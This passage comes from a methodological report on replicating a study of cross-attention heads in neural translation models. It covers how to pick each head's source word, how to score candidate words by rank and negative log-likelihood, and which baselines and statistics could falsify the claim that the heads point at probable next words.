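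Newer models may also have such tokens at the start of the sentence. *Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation for English-Tamil* (2026) plots the cross-attention of mBART, a multilingual translator, and finds the largest weights at the beginning and end of the source sentence. The first token in its plotted example is a language code. The study concludes that the model relies on global context and sentence-boundary information. Heads that use these tokens as an off switch would produce the same pattern of weights, and comparing the lengths of the value vectors could distinguish the two explanations.

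### Word pieces, ties and diffuse heads

There are two common ways to get from word pieces back to words. Kobayashi and colleagues, following Li and colleagues, add up the weights on the pieces of a source word and average over the pieces of a target word. Garg and colleagues, Zenkel and colleagues and *TransAlign* first align the pieces and then link two words if any of their pieces are linked.

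Choosing the word with the largest single weight can give a different result from adding the weights of each word's pieces. If a head gives 0.30 to "Herr" and 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 to the three pieces of "Burtone", the largest single weight is on "Herr", but "Burtone" has 0.36 in total. Adding better matches a claim about words, but it is biased towards long ones. When a head spreads its weight evenly, adding always picks the word with the most pieces, which tends to be a rare name. Checking how often the picked word is also the one with the most pieces would reveal this bias.

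Target words can be split into pieces too. Once the model has written "bur" and "t", the next piece is almost decided, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that attention often goes to end tokens at the last pieces of split words. Steps in the middle of a word provide little evidence of how a head chooses between source words, so it makes sense to test only the steps where a new word begins.

Exact ties between attention weights should be rare, but many models now run in 16-bit formats, whose coarse rounding makes ties more likely. In bfloat16, one of the most common of these formats, weights just below 0.25 come in steps of about 0.001. Software usually breaks a tie for the largest value by returning the first one, which would shift the picks towards the start of the sentence. Near-ties are a bigger problem, because a difference of 0.002 between two words' weights is no basis for saying that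 a head points at one of them.

Diffuse heads are the extreme case. A standard measure of spread is the entropy,

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and ln n when n tokens share it equally. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of tokens. The head from the earlier example with 0.70 on "hat" has an entropy of 0.98, or 2.7 effective tokens. The head with 0.24 on "hat" has an entropy of 1.60, or 5.0 effective tokens out of five.

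Attention weights can have low entropy and still be concentrated on the wrong word. Ding and colleagues measured the entropy of the averaged weights in German–English translators under forced decoding. A Transformer had an entropy of 1.73 and an alignment error rate (AER) of 53.4, while a recurrent model had an entropy of 1.75 and an AER of 42.8. The Transformer's weights were about as concentrated but more often on the wrong word, which is what an end token with a large share of the weight would cause.

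Some current systems drop unhelpful heads. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), an entry in a simultaneous speech translation competition, keeps eight heads per language pair. Its developers choose them beforehand on separate sentences, by how often each head's largest weight falls on the correct source word. This is sensible for a system that needs good alignments, but a test of whether every head aligns to a source word must also count diffuse heads, because they might prove the claim wrong.

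### A procedure for picking each head's source word

Sun and colleagues give no rules for handling end tokens, word pieces or ties, so anyone repeating their test has to choose their own. The procedure below sets these rules before any scores are computed.

1. Let the model translate each sentence freely and save the result. Then feed this translation back through the decoder in one pass, recording the cross-attention weights and value vectors of every head in every layer. Each position can draw only on earlier words, so the weights match those from the original translation, apart from rounding.
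2. Keep the steps where the next token starts a new word. Leave out the steps where the model is about to write the final punctuation mark or the end symbol, because a head on an end token may then be pointing at exactly the right place.
3. For each step, store the input word and the output word next to the weights. Many programs put a start symbol in front of the translation, and an error of one position in the indexing would exchange the two.
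4. For each head, compute the weight aⱼ and the contribution aⱼfⱼ for every source token.
5. Combine the pieces of each source word. Add their weights, and add their contribution vectors before taking the length. (Kobayashi and colleagues added the lengths, which misses any cancelling between pieces.)
6. If the largest weight is on an end token, or on another special token such as a language code, record that the head has no picked source word. Also record which word would have been picked with those tokens masked.
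7. Otherwise, the word with the largest weight is the picked source word. If a second word is within 0.01 of it, keep both and give each half the credit in later scores.
8. Save the largest weight, the entropy, the total weight on end tokens and the word with the largest contribution. Set the limit for calling a head diffuse before looking at any results.

The margin of 0.01 is arbitrary, and a careful test would repeat the analysis with other values. For the three heads in the "Er hat Hunger." example, at the step after "He", the record looks like this:

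| Head | Largest weight | Effective tokens | Weight on end tokens | Picked source word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 on "hat" | 2.7 | 0.10 | hat |
| Second | 0.24 on "hat" | 5.0 | 0.35 | hat, marked as diffuse |
| Third | 0.70 on the end symbol | 2.5 | 0.72 | none ("Hunger" if masked) |

A program that only looked for the largest weight would report "hat" twice and the end symbol once.

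## Running the rank and likelihood test

Sun and colleagues find each head's candidate word by using the translation model itself to translate the source word that the head picks. This step requires no extra data, but it is the least reliable part of the test.

### The model and the test data

Sun and colleagues trained a Chinese–English Transformer on 1.34 million sentence pairs from the Linguistic Data Consortium. They dropped pairs with more than 100 words on either side and split words into pieces using 30,000 merges. The model has six encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight heads per layer, with vectors of 512 numbers and feed-forward networks of 2,048 units. They used the Adam optimiser with 8,000 warm-up steps and label smoothing of 0.1, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token.

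Sun and colleagues measured the heads on MT03, the Chinese–English test set from a 2003 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST (2010), the text is newswire from Agence France-Presse and Xinhua, with four human translations of each sentence. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives its size as 919 sentences. If the translations average 25 to 30 words, there are roughly 200,000 picks across eight heads. MT03 was also the development set, which researchers use to compare settings, so it would be better to repeat the test on one of the three later NIST sets that Sun and colleagues kept for testing.

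Sun and colleagues tried decoders with one to twelve layers and chose two layers instead of the usual six. The two-layer model was more than twice as fast as the six-layer model. It scored 45.64 on MT03 in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations, compared with 45.83 for the six-layer model. They also found the alignments "more common and obvious" in shallower decoders, so the published ranks and NLLs come from a model chosen partly because it shows the effect clearly. For the other depths, they report translation quality and diversity but no ranks or NLLs.

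Decoder depth probably matters a lot. Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, trained a linear map to predict the next word from each decoder layer of English–German models. Skipping cross-attention in the last layer lowered prediction accuracy by 1.8 points in a six-layer decoder and by 28.1 points in a two-layer one. A shallow decoder relies much more on its last layer to bring in information from the source sentence.

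### From a picked word to a rank and an NLL

The test has five steps:

1. At each decoding step, take the picked source word of each head in the last decoder layer.
2. Translate each picked source word into the target language with the translation model. The result is the head's candidate word.
3. Find the candidate word in the model's distribution for the next word, and record its rank and NLL.
4. Count the ranks over all steps and heads, and average the NLLs for each head and then over the heads.
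5. For comparison, average the NLL of whichever word is first, third, fifth and so on at each step, and of a random word.

With yₕₜ for the candidate word of head h at step t, pₜ for the model's probabilities at that step and T for the number of steps, the score of a head is

NLLₕ = −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₕₜ)

Suppose a model with four heads is about to write the first word of a translation of "Gestern fielen die Preise." (word for word, "yesterday fell the prices"). Both "Yesterday prices fell" and "Prices fell yesterday" would do. The heads have these invented weights:

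| Head | Gestern | fielen | die | Preise | . | end symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The most probable next words are "yesterday" at 0.46, "prices" at 0.30 and "the" at 0.12. Looking up the candidate words gives:

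| Head | Picked source word | Candidate word | Probability | Rank | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gestern | yesterday | 0.46 | 1 | 0.78 |
| B | Preise | prices | 0.30 | 2 | 1.20 |
| C | fielen | fell | 0.0004 | 140 | 7.82 |
| D | none | none | – | – | – |

Heads A and B behave as claimed, since they point to different source words and the translation of either could come next. Head C points to a word whose translation is unlikely to start an English sentence. The three NLLs average 3.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3.8%.

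But "Preise" can also mean "prizes". If the model translated the word on its own as "prizes", and "prizes" had a probability of 0.0002 at this step, head B would have an NLL of 8.52 and the average would be 5.7, even though the attention weights would be the same. Head D can also distort the average. If a researcher scored it on the probability that the sentence ends immediately, and that probability was one in a million, the original average would rise from 3.3 to 5.9.

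### The published scores

Sun and colleagues plot how often the candidate words had each of the top 100 ranks, and conclude that the vast majority of heads align to the most probable words. The plot leaves out every candidate word that ranked lower, and they don't say how many there were. With 30,000 merges, the vocabulary should have about 30,000 entries, so the plot omits nearly all possible ranks.

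The NLLs have no such cut-off. The table below lists all of them in order, with the corresponding probabilities added.

| Word looked up | Average NLL | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.59 | 55% |
| Rank 3 | 4.12 | 1.6% |
| Head 2 | 4.69 | 0.92% |
| Head 3 | 5.04 | 0.65% |
| Head 0 | 5.05 | 0.64% |
| Rank 5 | 5.19 | 0.56% |
| **Average of the eight heads** | **5.27** | **0.51%** |
| Head 7 | 5.32 | 0.49% |
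| Head 4 | 5.33 | 0.48% |
| Head 1 | 5.40 | 0.45% |
| Rank 6 | 5.53 | 0.40% |
| Head 6 | 5.68 | 0.34% |
| Head 5 | 5.72 | 0.33% |
| Rank 10 | 6.40 | 0.17% |
| Rank 100 | 9.47 | 0.008% |
| Rank 1000 | 11.54 | 0.001% |
| Random | 13.57 | 0.0001% |

The heads' candidate words have a probability of about half a percent. That is about 4,000 times the probability of a random word but about 1/108 that of the top-ranked word, so whether it counts as "highly likely" depends on the comparison. The model's probabilities fall so steeply that even the third-ranked word gets only 1.6%. The heads are fairly similar, differing by at most a factor of 2.8.

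These probabilities are geometric means. Averaging logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives

exp((1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

A geometric mean is much more sensitive to small values than an ordinary mean. If a head's candidate word ranked first at one step and 1,000th at the next, with the typical NLLs from the table, the average NLL would be 6.07. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.23%, while the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is about 28%.

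Sun and colleagues write that the chosen words "are ranked around 5th on average". They seem to have inferred this from the table, where 5.27 falls between the scores for ranks 5 and 6, rather than by averaging the ranks. The two methods can give very different results. The head that alternates between rank 1 and rank 1,000 has a mean rank of about 500, but its average NLL falls between those of ranks 6 and 10. A single average can therefore hide very different patterns of picks.

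Label smoothing also affects the scale of the NLLs. With a setting of 0.1 and about 30,000 tokens, the training target for each wrong token is a probability of about 0.0000033, or an NLL of 12.6. The random word's score of 13.57 is close to this. A model trained without label smoothing could give bad candidate words much higher NLLs even if its attention and word rankings were the same. NLLs from two models are therefore hard to compare directly, so it is safer to compare a head with the rank scores from its own model.

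### Translating a word without its sentence

Sun and colleagues' "he said:" example shows how a head can pick a good source word and still score badly. When they made every head use the attention weights of the head focused on 下降 ("decline"), the model continued with "the decline in exports". "Decline" was one step early because "the" came first. English often needs an article or auxiliary verb before the word that a head points at, and Chinese has no articles for the head to point at.

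The same sentence has problems with inflection and ambiguity. In the three translations that Sun and colleagues show, 下降 becomes "decline" twice and "declined" once. The model produces only one form when it translates the word alone, so the test ignores the probability of the other. The word 出口 means "exports" here but can also mean "exit", and only the rest of the sentence rules that out.

Transformer translators are also worse at very short inputs. *Challenges of Neural Machine Translation for Short Texts* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested inputs of up to ten tokens. The English–German translations of these inputs had more added words and slightly more wrong words than translations of longer inputs. Wan and colleagues attributed the added words to the scarcity of short sentences in the training data and the wrong words to the lack of context. Ten volunteers rated 100 of the Chinese–English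 translations, giving an average of 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 4. These short inputs averaged about 7.6 tokens, so a single word gives the model even less context.

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes the errors a multilingual model made on one-word inputs. The model often produced longer outputs, listing alternative translations or adding frequent tokens. It also copied some inputs and gave the same output for different words. For languages with more training data, such as Ilocano, it tended to give a single correct word. A Chinese–English model should have fewer of these problems than one for a language with very little data, but Sun and colleagues don't report how often their candidate words were correct.

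Function words can make a head look better than it is. The Chinese particle 的 links a description to a noun, and English may express it as "of", as "'s" or not at all. The translation model will produce some output for 的 even when English would omit it. If that output is "of" or "the", the candidate word will be fairly probable at many steps because it is common. Errors in the translation step can therefore lower an NLL as well as raise it.

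#### Candidate words in several pieces

If a candidate word is split into several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditioned on the pieces before it. For example, if the first piece has a probability of 0.04 and the second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, the word has a probability of 0.02 and an NLL of 3.91. Using only the first piece gives an NLL of 3.22, which makes the word look too likely because other words may begin with the same piece.

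*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that the product is correct when the tokens mark where words end, as they do in the original form of Sun and colleagues' method of splitting words. The GPT models and Mistral instead mark where words begin, so the probability of the token "price" also covers words that continue with another token, such as "prices". The fix is to multiply the product by the probability that the token after the candidate starts a new word, and divide it by the probability that the token in the candidate's first position does.

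A rank has no equivalent fix, since no list contains every possible word. A researcher can rank the first piece and label the result as a first-piece rank, or calculate ranks only for candidate words that are a single token. The second option is cleaner but leaves out rare words and names, which often depend most on the source sentence.

#### Picks that land on end tokens

Sun and colleagues don't say whether they scored picks on end tokens. If they did, each full stop in the middle of a sentence would have given a very high NLL, and the heads' average of 5.27 would understate how well they do on real words. If not, the average covers only the steps at which a head picked a word.

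This choice could matter more in current models. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examined the multilingual translator NLLB-200 on four African languages. The end symbol received about 83% of the cross-attention and content tokens about 12%. If individual heads resemble this average, their highest attention weight will usually fall on the end symbol, leaving the test few words to score.

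In *Mask-Align* (2020), a neural word aligner, the final punctuation mark collected attention in most sentences that had one. Ignoring the attention weights on that mark lowered the alignment error rate (AER) of the version with ordinary attention by more than seven points.

### Other ways to find a candidate word

A bilingual lexicon avoids the problems of one-word inputs. Looking up the source word that a model points to is an old idea in neural translation. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a translator to output the source position of each word missing from its vocabulary, then translated that source word with a dictionary. This improved English–French translation by up to 2.8 BLEU points. But rare words are easier to translate with a dictionary than common words, which tend to have more meanings.

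Lexicons made from word alignments also give a probability for each translation. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) uses these probabilities to predict the next word, weighting each source word's translations by the attention that word receives. Doing this for one head would use all of its weights instead of only the largest, so if a head put 0.45 on one word and 0.40 on another, both words would count.

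The researcher can find the candidate word in context by using an automatic aligner to match the model's finished translation to the source sentence, then taking the target word linked to each picked source word. This shows which meaning of 出口 applies and gives an inflected form that the model used. The form may still be wrong for the step under test. If the model goes on to write "exports have declined", the aligner links 下降 to "declined", but the alternative available after "he said:" was "the decline".

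Aligners also leave words without links. In *Lexical Tone and Word Order Matter in Translation* (2026), an aligner trained without human links found 48.5% of the human links on 900 Chinese newswire sentences, and 80.5% of the links it made were correct. If this test used that aligner, a large share of the picks could have no candidate word. Aligners built on multilingual language models find more of the links. In the English–Chinese development results of *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), the best one found 81.9% of the links, and 88.0% of the links it made were correct. Two others found 75.7% and 67.0%.

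Even a good aligner has trouble when the two languages phrase an idea differently. *OmniAlign* (2026) gives the example of "failure" and 没有成功, literally "did not succeed". Weaker versions of its model often link "failure" only to 成功 ("succeed") and miss the negation. A head attending to 没有 would then have no candidate word, while the candidate for a head attending to 成功 would have the opposite meaning.

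A set of accepted translations handles synonyms better than any single candidate word. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the multilingual dictionary BabelNet to study word translation in large language models. For "shop" in French, they accepted "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They added up the probabilities of these words' first tokens and checked that the sets for different concepts shared no first tokens. With inflected forms included, the set for 下降 could contain "decline", "declined", "fall", "fell", "drop" and "dropped". But a larger set has a higher total probability whatever the head does, so a comparison with random words needs random sets of the same size.

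Another option is to read the candidate word from the encoder's vector at the picked position, which already reflects the rest of the sentence. Xu and colleagues did this with a trained linear map and the translation model's output layer. From the last encoder layer, the map predicted the right target word 49.2% of the time, compared with 23.7% when the encoder had random weights. They trained the map on a weighted mix of all the cross-attention weights because a source word may have several counterparts or none, and a single pick can't represent either case. Using this map to test attention heads would be partly circular, since those heads would have helped to define the right answers.

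Some current work doesn't use a candidate word. *AlignAtt4LLM* scored its heads against word links that GPT-5-mini had made. This method avoids every problem of translating isolated words but, like the AER, counts a head as wrong when it attends to an alternative next word.

Scoring against accepted sets seems the best main measure for a repeat of the test, because it removes the penalty for choosing the wrong synonym or inflected form. Scores for single candidate words from the translation model are still worth computing, because only they can be compared with the published 5.27.

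### Details to settle before a repeat

Sun and colleagues leave several details unstated, and each could change the scores:

- **The translation so far.** They don't say whether they used free or forced decoding. With free decoding and beam search, it is simplest to score only the translation that wins.
- **Word boundaries.** Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program has to decide where words begin and end. A different program can turn one picked source word into two, so the repeat should name the program and its version.
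- **The one-word input.** They don't say whether the picked word went in alone or with a full stop, or what they did with outputs of several words. Translating each distinct source word once and saving the list keeps the candidates consistent and lets a bilingual reader check a sample.
- **Missing candidates.** A repeat should report how many picked source words had no usable translation, and keep them out of the main average along with the picks on end tokens.
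- **The random word.** Its NLL of 13.57 is higher than that of the 1,000th-ranked word, which suggests a random entry from the whole vocabulary. Translating a random word of the same source sentence would be a much harder comparison to beat.
- **Repeated training.** They report one set of scores and don't mention training the model more than once. Head 2 in one training run has no particular relation to head 2 in another, so a repeat with several runs should compare the sorted scores of the heads, or their averages.

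If you save the candidate word, rank and NLL for every head and step, along with the total probability of the accepted set, you can change most of these choices later without rerunning the model. The full list of ranks would also give the share of candidate words below rank 100, which is missing from the published plot.

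## Choosing baselines and statistics that could prove the claim wrong

Sun and colleagues compare the heads' average NLL of 5.27 with 13.57 for a random word and with the scores of top-ranked words. The comparison with a random word rules out little more than heads whose picks have nothing to do with the translation, because the translation of almost any source word is likelier than a random vocabulary entry. The comparison with the fifth-ranked word seems stricter, but very different sets of picks can have the same average.

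### Picks that average 5.27

If a share s of the candidate words rank first and the rest are random words, the average NLL is

0.59s + 13.57(1 − s)

which equals 5.27 when s is 0.64. A mixture of 47% rank-1 words and 53% rank-100 words has the same average. These are new calculations from the published NLLs, not results that Sun and colleagues report. They assume that words of a given rank are about as probable at the steps where heads pick them as at other steps. The table compares both mixtures with heads that really do stay at ranks 5 and 6.

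| Candidate words | Median rank | Mean rank | At rank 1 | In top 5 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% rank 5, 24% rank 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| 47% rank 1, 53% rank 100 | 100 | 53 | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| 64% rank 1, 36% random | 1 | about 5,400 | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The median separates all three cases, but it would look excellent in the last one, where more than a third of the picks are worthless. The share within the top 100 reveals that problem but doesn't separate the first two rows. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022), which covers the same choice in another field, notes that a top-k share doesn't distinguish a word just outside the top k from one thousands of places lower. The mean rank has the opposite weakness, since a few terrible picks can dominate it. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole curve, showing the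 share of candidate words at rank k or better for every k up to the vocabulary size. Readers can get the median and all the top-k shares from it.

Sun and colleagues' conclusion from their rank plot fits either mixture better than it fits a steady rank of 5. If the ranks are a mixture, a large minority of the picks have very improbable candidate words, and the average can't show whether those are real failures, picks on end tokens or bad one-word translations.

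How good a rank is also depends on how many words are in the list. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) points out that a mean rank of 10 may be strong among a million candidates but is about what random scores would give among 20. So it is worth also ranking each head's candidate word among the translations of the words in its own source sentence. A word ranked fifth out of 30,000 could also be fifth among the nine from its sentence, which is the average rank a random choice would get.

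### Controls from the same source sentence

In the "Gestern fielen die Preise." example, the three heads with a picked source word averaged an NLL of 3.27, while the translations of all four source words ("yesterday", "fell", "the" and "prices") averaged 2.98. Choosing a source word blindly would therefore have done slightly better than the heads, even though the heads are more than ten points better than the published random word.

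Stronger controls take their words from the source sentence and translate them in the same way as the heads' picks. Suppose the model has now written "Yesterday" and gives "prices" a probability of 0.55, "the" 0.25, "fell" 0.01 and a second "yesterday" 0.0001. Head B still points at "Preise", so its NLL is 0.60. With these invented figures, four controls score as follows:

| Control | NLL at this step | What it would mean if heads scored no better overall |
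|---|---|---|
| A random word of the source sentence | 3.95 | The picks match the topic of the sentence and nothing more |
| A random source word not yet translated | 2.20 | The picks avoid finished words but don't favour the next one |
| The next word in source order ("fielen") | 4.61 | Reading from left to right explains the picks equally well |
| Head B's own pick from the previous step ("Preise") | 0.60 | The head favours certain words whatever the step |

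Any result in the last column would count against the claim that heads align to words likely to come next. At this step, Head B beats the first three controls and ties with the fourth, but one step isn't enough to tell whether it attends to the noun because "prices" is likely to come next or because it always attends to the noun.

Averaging over all the source words gives the exact expected score for a random source word, so no sampling is needed. But function words such as "the" are probable at many steps, so a sentence full of articles raises this control's score and puts a head that prefers content words at a disadvantage. A stricter control averages only over source words of the same class as the head's pick.

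Finding the source words not yet translated requires an automatic aligner to link the finished translation to its source. A source word counts as translated once the model has generated every target word linked to it, and words without links must be excluded from the control. Near the end of the sentence, only one or two untranslated words remain and the control is very likely to pick the right one, so the fairest comparison uses steps with at least three words left.

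#### Source order

When two languages have similar word order, a translation model could do fairly well by moving its attention through the source sentence at a steady pace. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) tested models whose cross-attention followed such a rule. It divided the average source length by the average target length to get a ratio γ, then centred the attention for target position i on source position γi or one of its neighbours, so no head could respond to the words themselves. An English–German model with fixed self-attention scored 30.3 BLEU with learned cross-attention and 21.1 with the position rule. Adding one learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer raised the score to about 28.

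The rule lowered the English–French score from 39.1 to 35.6 and the English–Japanese score from 20.7 to 10.6. Word order is a likely reason for the difference, although the French model was also larger and had far more training data. You et al. trained their models with the rule in place, so these scores don't measure how often the rule finds the right word. They do suggest that source order is a much harder baseline to beat for French than for Japanese.

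Comparing attention heads with simple position rules has changed conclusions about them before. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether heads in BERT point from a word to the one it depends on grammatically. For nouns that modify another noun, the best head was right 70.4% of the time, and always choosing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. For direct objects, the best head was right 86.8% of the time, and always choosing the word at the best fixed offset was right 40.0% of the time. Without the baseline, both heads would appear to track grammar. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) similarly found heads that beat baselines on particular relations, but no single head that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial rule.

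For translation, the informative steps are those where the model departs from source order, as when it writes "prices" before "fell". At the other steps, the control already picks the right word, so no head can do better. It is also useful to score the words on either side of each pick. If the left-hand neighbours consistently score higher than the picks, the head's attention may be shifted by one position, as it was in the German–English model in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*.

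#### Picks from other steps

The comparison with other steps is more useful as a curve than as a single number. For each lag k, let L(k) be the average NLL at step t + k of the candidate word that the head picked at step t. L(k) is lowest at k = 0 for a head that aligns to the next word, and at k = −1 for a head that aligns to the word just written. If a head points one word ahead, for example at 下降 ("decline") when the model is about to write "the", the minimum is at k = 1. The curve shows that this head was early, whereas the score at k = 0 alone would register only an error. A flat curve would count against the claim, because the picks would then contain no information about timing.

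#### Shuffled and untrained attention

Shuffling a head's weights over the source positions is another common control. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) does this in language models and leaves out the first token, which tends to collect attention whatever the text. In a translation model, the end tokens should stay fixed for the same reason. If the test uses only the largest weight, shuffling is equivalent to the random-source-word baseline, because the largest weight lands on a random word. Shuffling is a different control only when the score uses all the weights, because it then compares the real head with one whose attention is exactly as concentrated.

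*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a network with some or all of its weights randomised. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. For a translation model, one could randomise only the query and key matrices of the last cross-attention layer, feed in the original translation, and score the new picks with the original model's probabilities. These picks may still favour some words, such as those with unusually long encoder vectors. If the trained heads scored no better, their scores would be due to the encoder rather than to anything the heads had learned about which words to attend to.

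### Whether the heads choose different words

Heads can have low NLLs even if they all point at the same word. If all eight pointed at the source of the top-ranked word at every step, their average NLL would be 0.59, far better than the published score, but the claim that they spread over several words would be false. Because only one word can rank first at each step, the mixture with 64% rank-1 words would have an average of about five heads per step sharing the same candidate word.

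If eight heads each pick a different candidate word, the best they can do is ranks 1 to 8, which average an NLL of about 4.3 when we interpolate between the published ranks. A score of 5.27 would be quite good if the heads picked eight different words, but poor if they all picked the same one. We can't interpret that score well without knowing how much the picks overlap. Sun and colleagues note that they may overlap but don't report how often.

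The method for varied translations already includes the right count, nᵢ, which is the number of heads whose picked source word is word i. These counts add up to the number of heads H, or to the number of heads that still have a pick if we leave out picks on end tokens. The number of distinct picks is the number of words with nᵢ above zero, and the largest nᵢ is the number of heads that picked the most popular word.

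If every head chose uniformly at random among n source words, each word would escape all H heads with probability (1 − 1/n)^H. The expected number of distinct picks is therefore

n[1 − (1 − 1/n)^H]

If eight heads each picked a source word uniformly at random, they would pick an average of 5.7 different words in a ten-word sentence, 7.0 in a 25-word sentence and 3.6 in a four-word sentence. A comparison between models therefore needs to use the same sentences. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) found that the average largest attention weight of a head also changes with sentence length.

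When only two or three words could plausibly come next, heads that behave as claimed should make two or three distinct picks, well below the number expected by chance. A higher count is therefore not always stronger evidence for the claim. A better measure counts the distinct candidate words that also rank in the model's top ten. Heads that pick at random would score badly on this measure, as would heads that all pick the same word.

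#### Indirect evidence of overlap

Sun and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that heads often pick the same source word. Their method intervenes at a step only if no source word is picked by more than K heads. Translations were no more varied with K at 1 or 2, but were clearly more varied from K = 3. If eight heads picked at random among 25 words, no word would have more than two heads at 92% of steps, according to a calculation made for this report. With K = 2, the method would then have intervened at almost every step and should have produced more varied translations. Since it did not, three or more heads probably share a pick at most steps. Some of that overlap may be on end tokens, which Sun and colleagues' rule appears to count like any other position.

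#### A shuffled control for overlap

The uniform chance level doesn't account for heads that may pick some words more often than others, such as nouns or the start of the sentence. A researcher can correct for this by shuffling each head's picks across the decoding steps within a sentence, separately for each head. This preserves how often each head picks each word but removes any coordination between heads at a given step. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times gives a range for the number of distinct picks expected without such coordination.

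If each of eight heads stays on a different word, they pick eight distinct words both before and after shuffling, so this control would show that the variety has nothing to do with the next word. Fewer distinct picks in the real data than in the shuffled data would mean that the heads converge at each step. Some convergence is inevitable because all the heads move through the sentence as the translation progresses, but shuffling only among steps a few words apart removes most of that effect.

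### Disagreement scores from whole attention maps

The best-known measurement of disagreement between heads seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, concluded that almost all heads attend to the same positions. They trained a Chinese–English Transformer on 20 million sentence pairs and scored the attention maps of its heads on the validation set. For every pair of heads, including each head with itself, they multiplied the two maps cell by cell and added up the results:

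D = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aⁱ ⊙ Aʲ|

They reported exp(D), which increases with disagreement and has a stated maximum of 1. The standard model scored 0.007. The first layer scored 0.040, and the other five scored between 0.002 and 0.009.

These maps come from the encoder's self-attention, so they don't measure the cross-attention heads that the claim is about. The formula also has a problem of its own. Adding up the products over all pairs of heads is the same as squaring the average map Ā:

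(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aⁱ ⊙ Aʲ| = Σ Ā²

where the sum on the right runs over the cells of the map. The score therefore depends only on the average of the heads, and loses the same information about individual heads as adding up their weights does.

The score also depends on sentence length. If eight heads disagree completely, each putting all its weight on a different word at each of 40 positions, the sum is 40/8 = 5 and the score is exp(−5), or 0.007, the same as the published score. Eight identical heads with flat weights score exp(−1), or 0.37, the highest value the formula allows. In a sentence of 25 tokens, a score of 0.007 would mean that the average weights cover about five positions equally. The heads could be on different words among those five, or they could all spread over the same five. These are new calculations from the published formula, and they leave the conclusion about identical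 positions unsupported.

The training experiments are more informative. Li, Tu and colleagues added terms to the training objective that rewarded disagreement between the encoder heads. BLEU rose from 24.13 to 24.42 when they rewarded different positions, 24.64 for different value vectors and 24.78 for different head outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) again found that rewarding different outputs worked best in *On the diversity of multi-head attention*, the extended version of this work. Useful differences between heads may thus lie more in what they extract from a word than in which word they attend to. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, also doubt that attending to several positions explains the success of multiple heads, since a deeper stack of single-head layers can also attend to several positions. They suggest that the main advantage of multiple heads is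 more stable training.

Two other measures avoid the length problem. *EIT* (2022) computes the cosine similarity of two heads' weights at each position and averages over positions, leaving out comparisons of a head with itself. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average weights minus the average entropy of the individual heads, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. Identical heads score 0 however flat their weights are, and eight heads that each focus sharply on a different word of a 40-word sentence score 0.56.

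Correia and colleagues applied this measure to cross-attention in six-layer English–German translators with eight heads per layer. Disagreement appeared to peak in the middle layers. This gives no reason to think that heads differ most in the last layer, but it doesn't refute a claim about that layer, which could still have enough variety. Whole-map measures also include the small weights and the end tokens, so they can supplement the count of distinct picks but not replace it.

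### How sure the result is

#### Resampling by sentence

The roughly 200,000 picks on the MT03 test set are not independent, because eight heads at one step share the same probabilities and neighbouring steps share most of the translation so far. If the correlation between picks from the same sentence is only 0.05, then with about 218 picks per sentence, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 217 × 0.05, or about 12. The true margin of error is then about 3.4 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

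The bootstrap deals with this if it draws whole sentences. Each repetition draws 919 sentences with replacement from the 919 in MT03, keeps every head and step of each drawn sentence, and computes the difference between the heads' average NLL and the control's. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. Scoring the heads and the control on the same draws cancels much of the variation in sentence difficulty. Translation researchers already use this kind of paired resampling to compare BLEU scores, as in *Mixed Multi-Head Self-Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (Cui, Iida and colleagues, 2019).

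#### Several training runs

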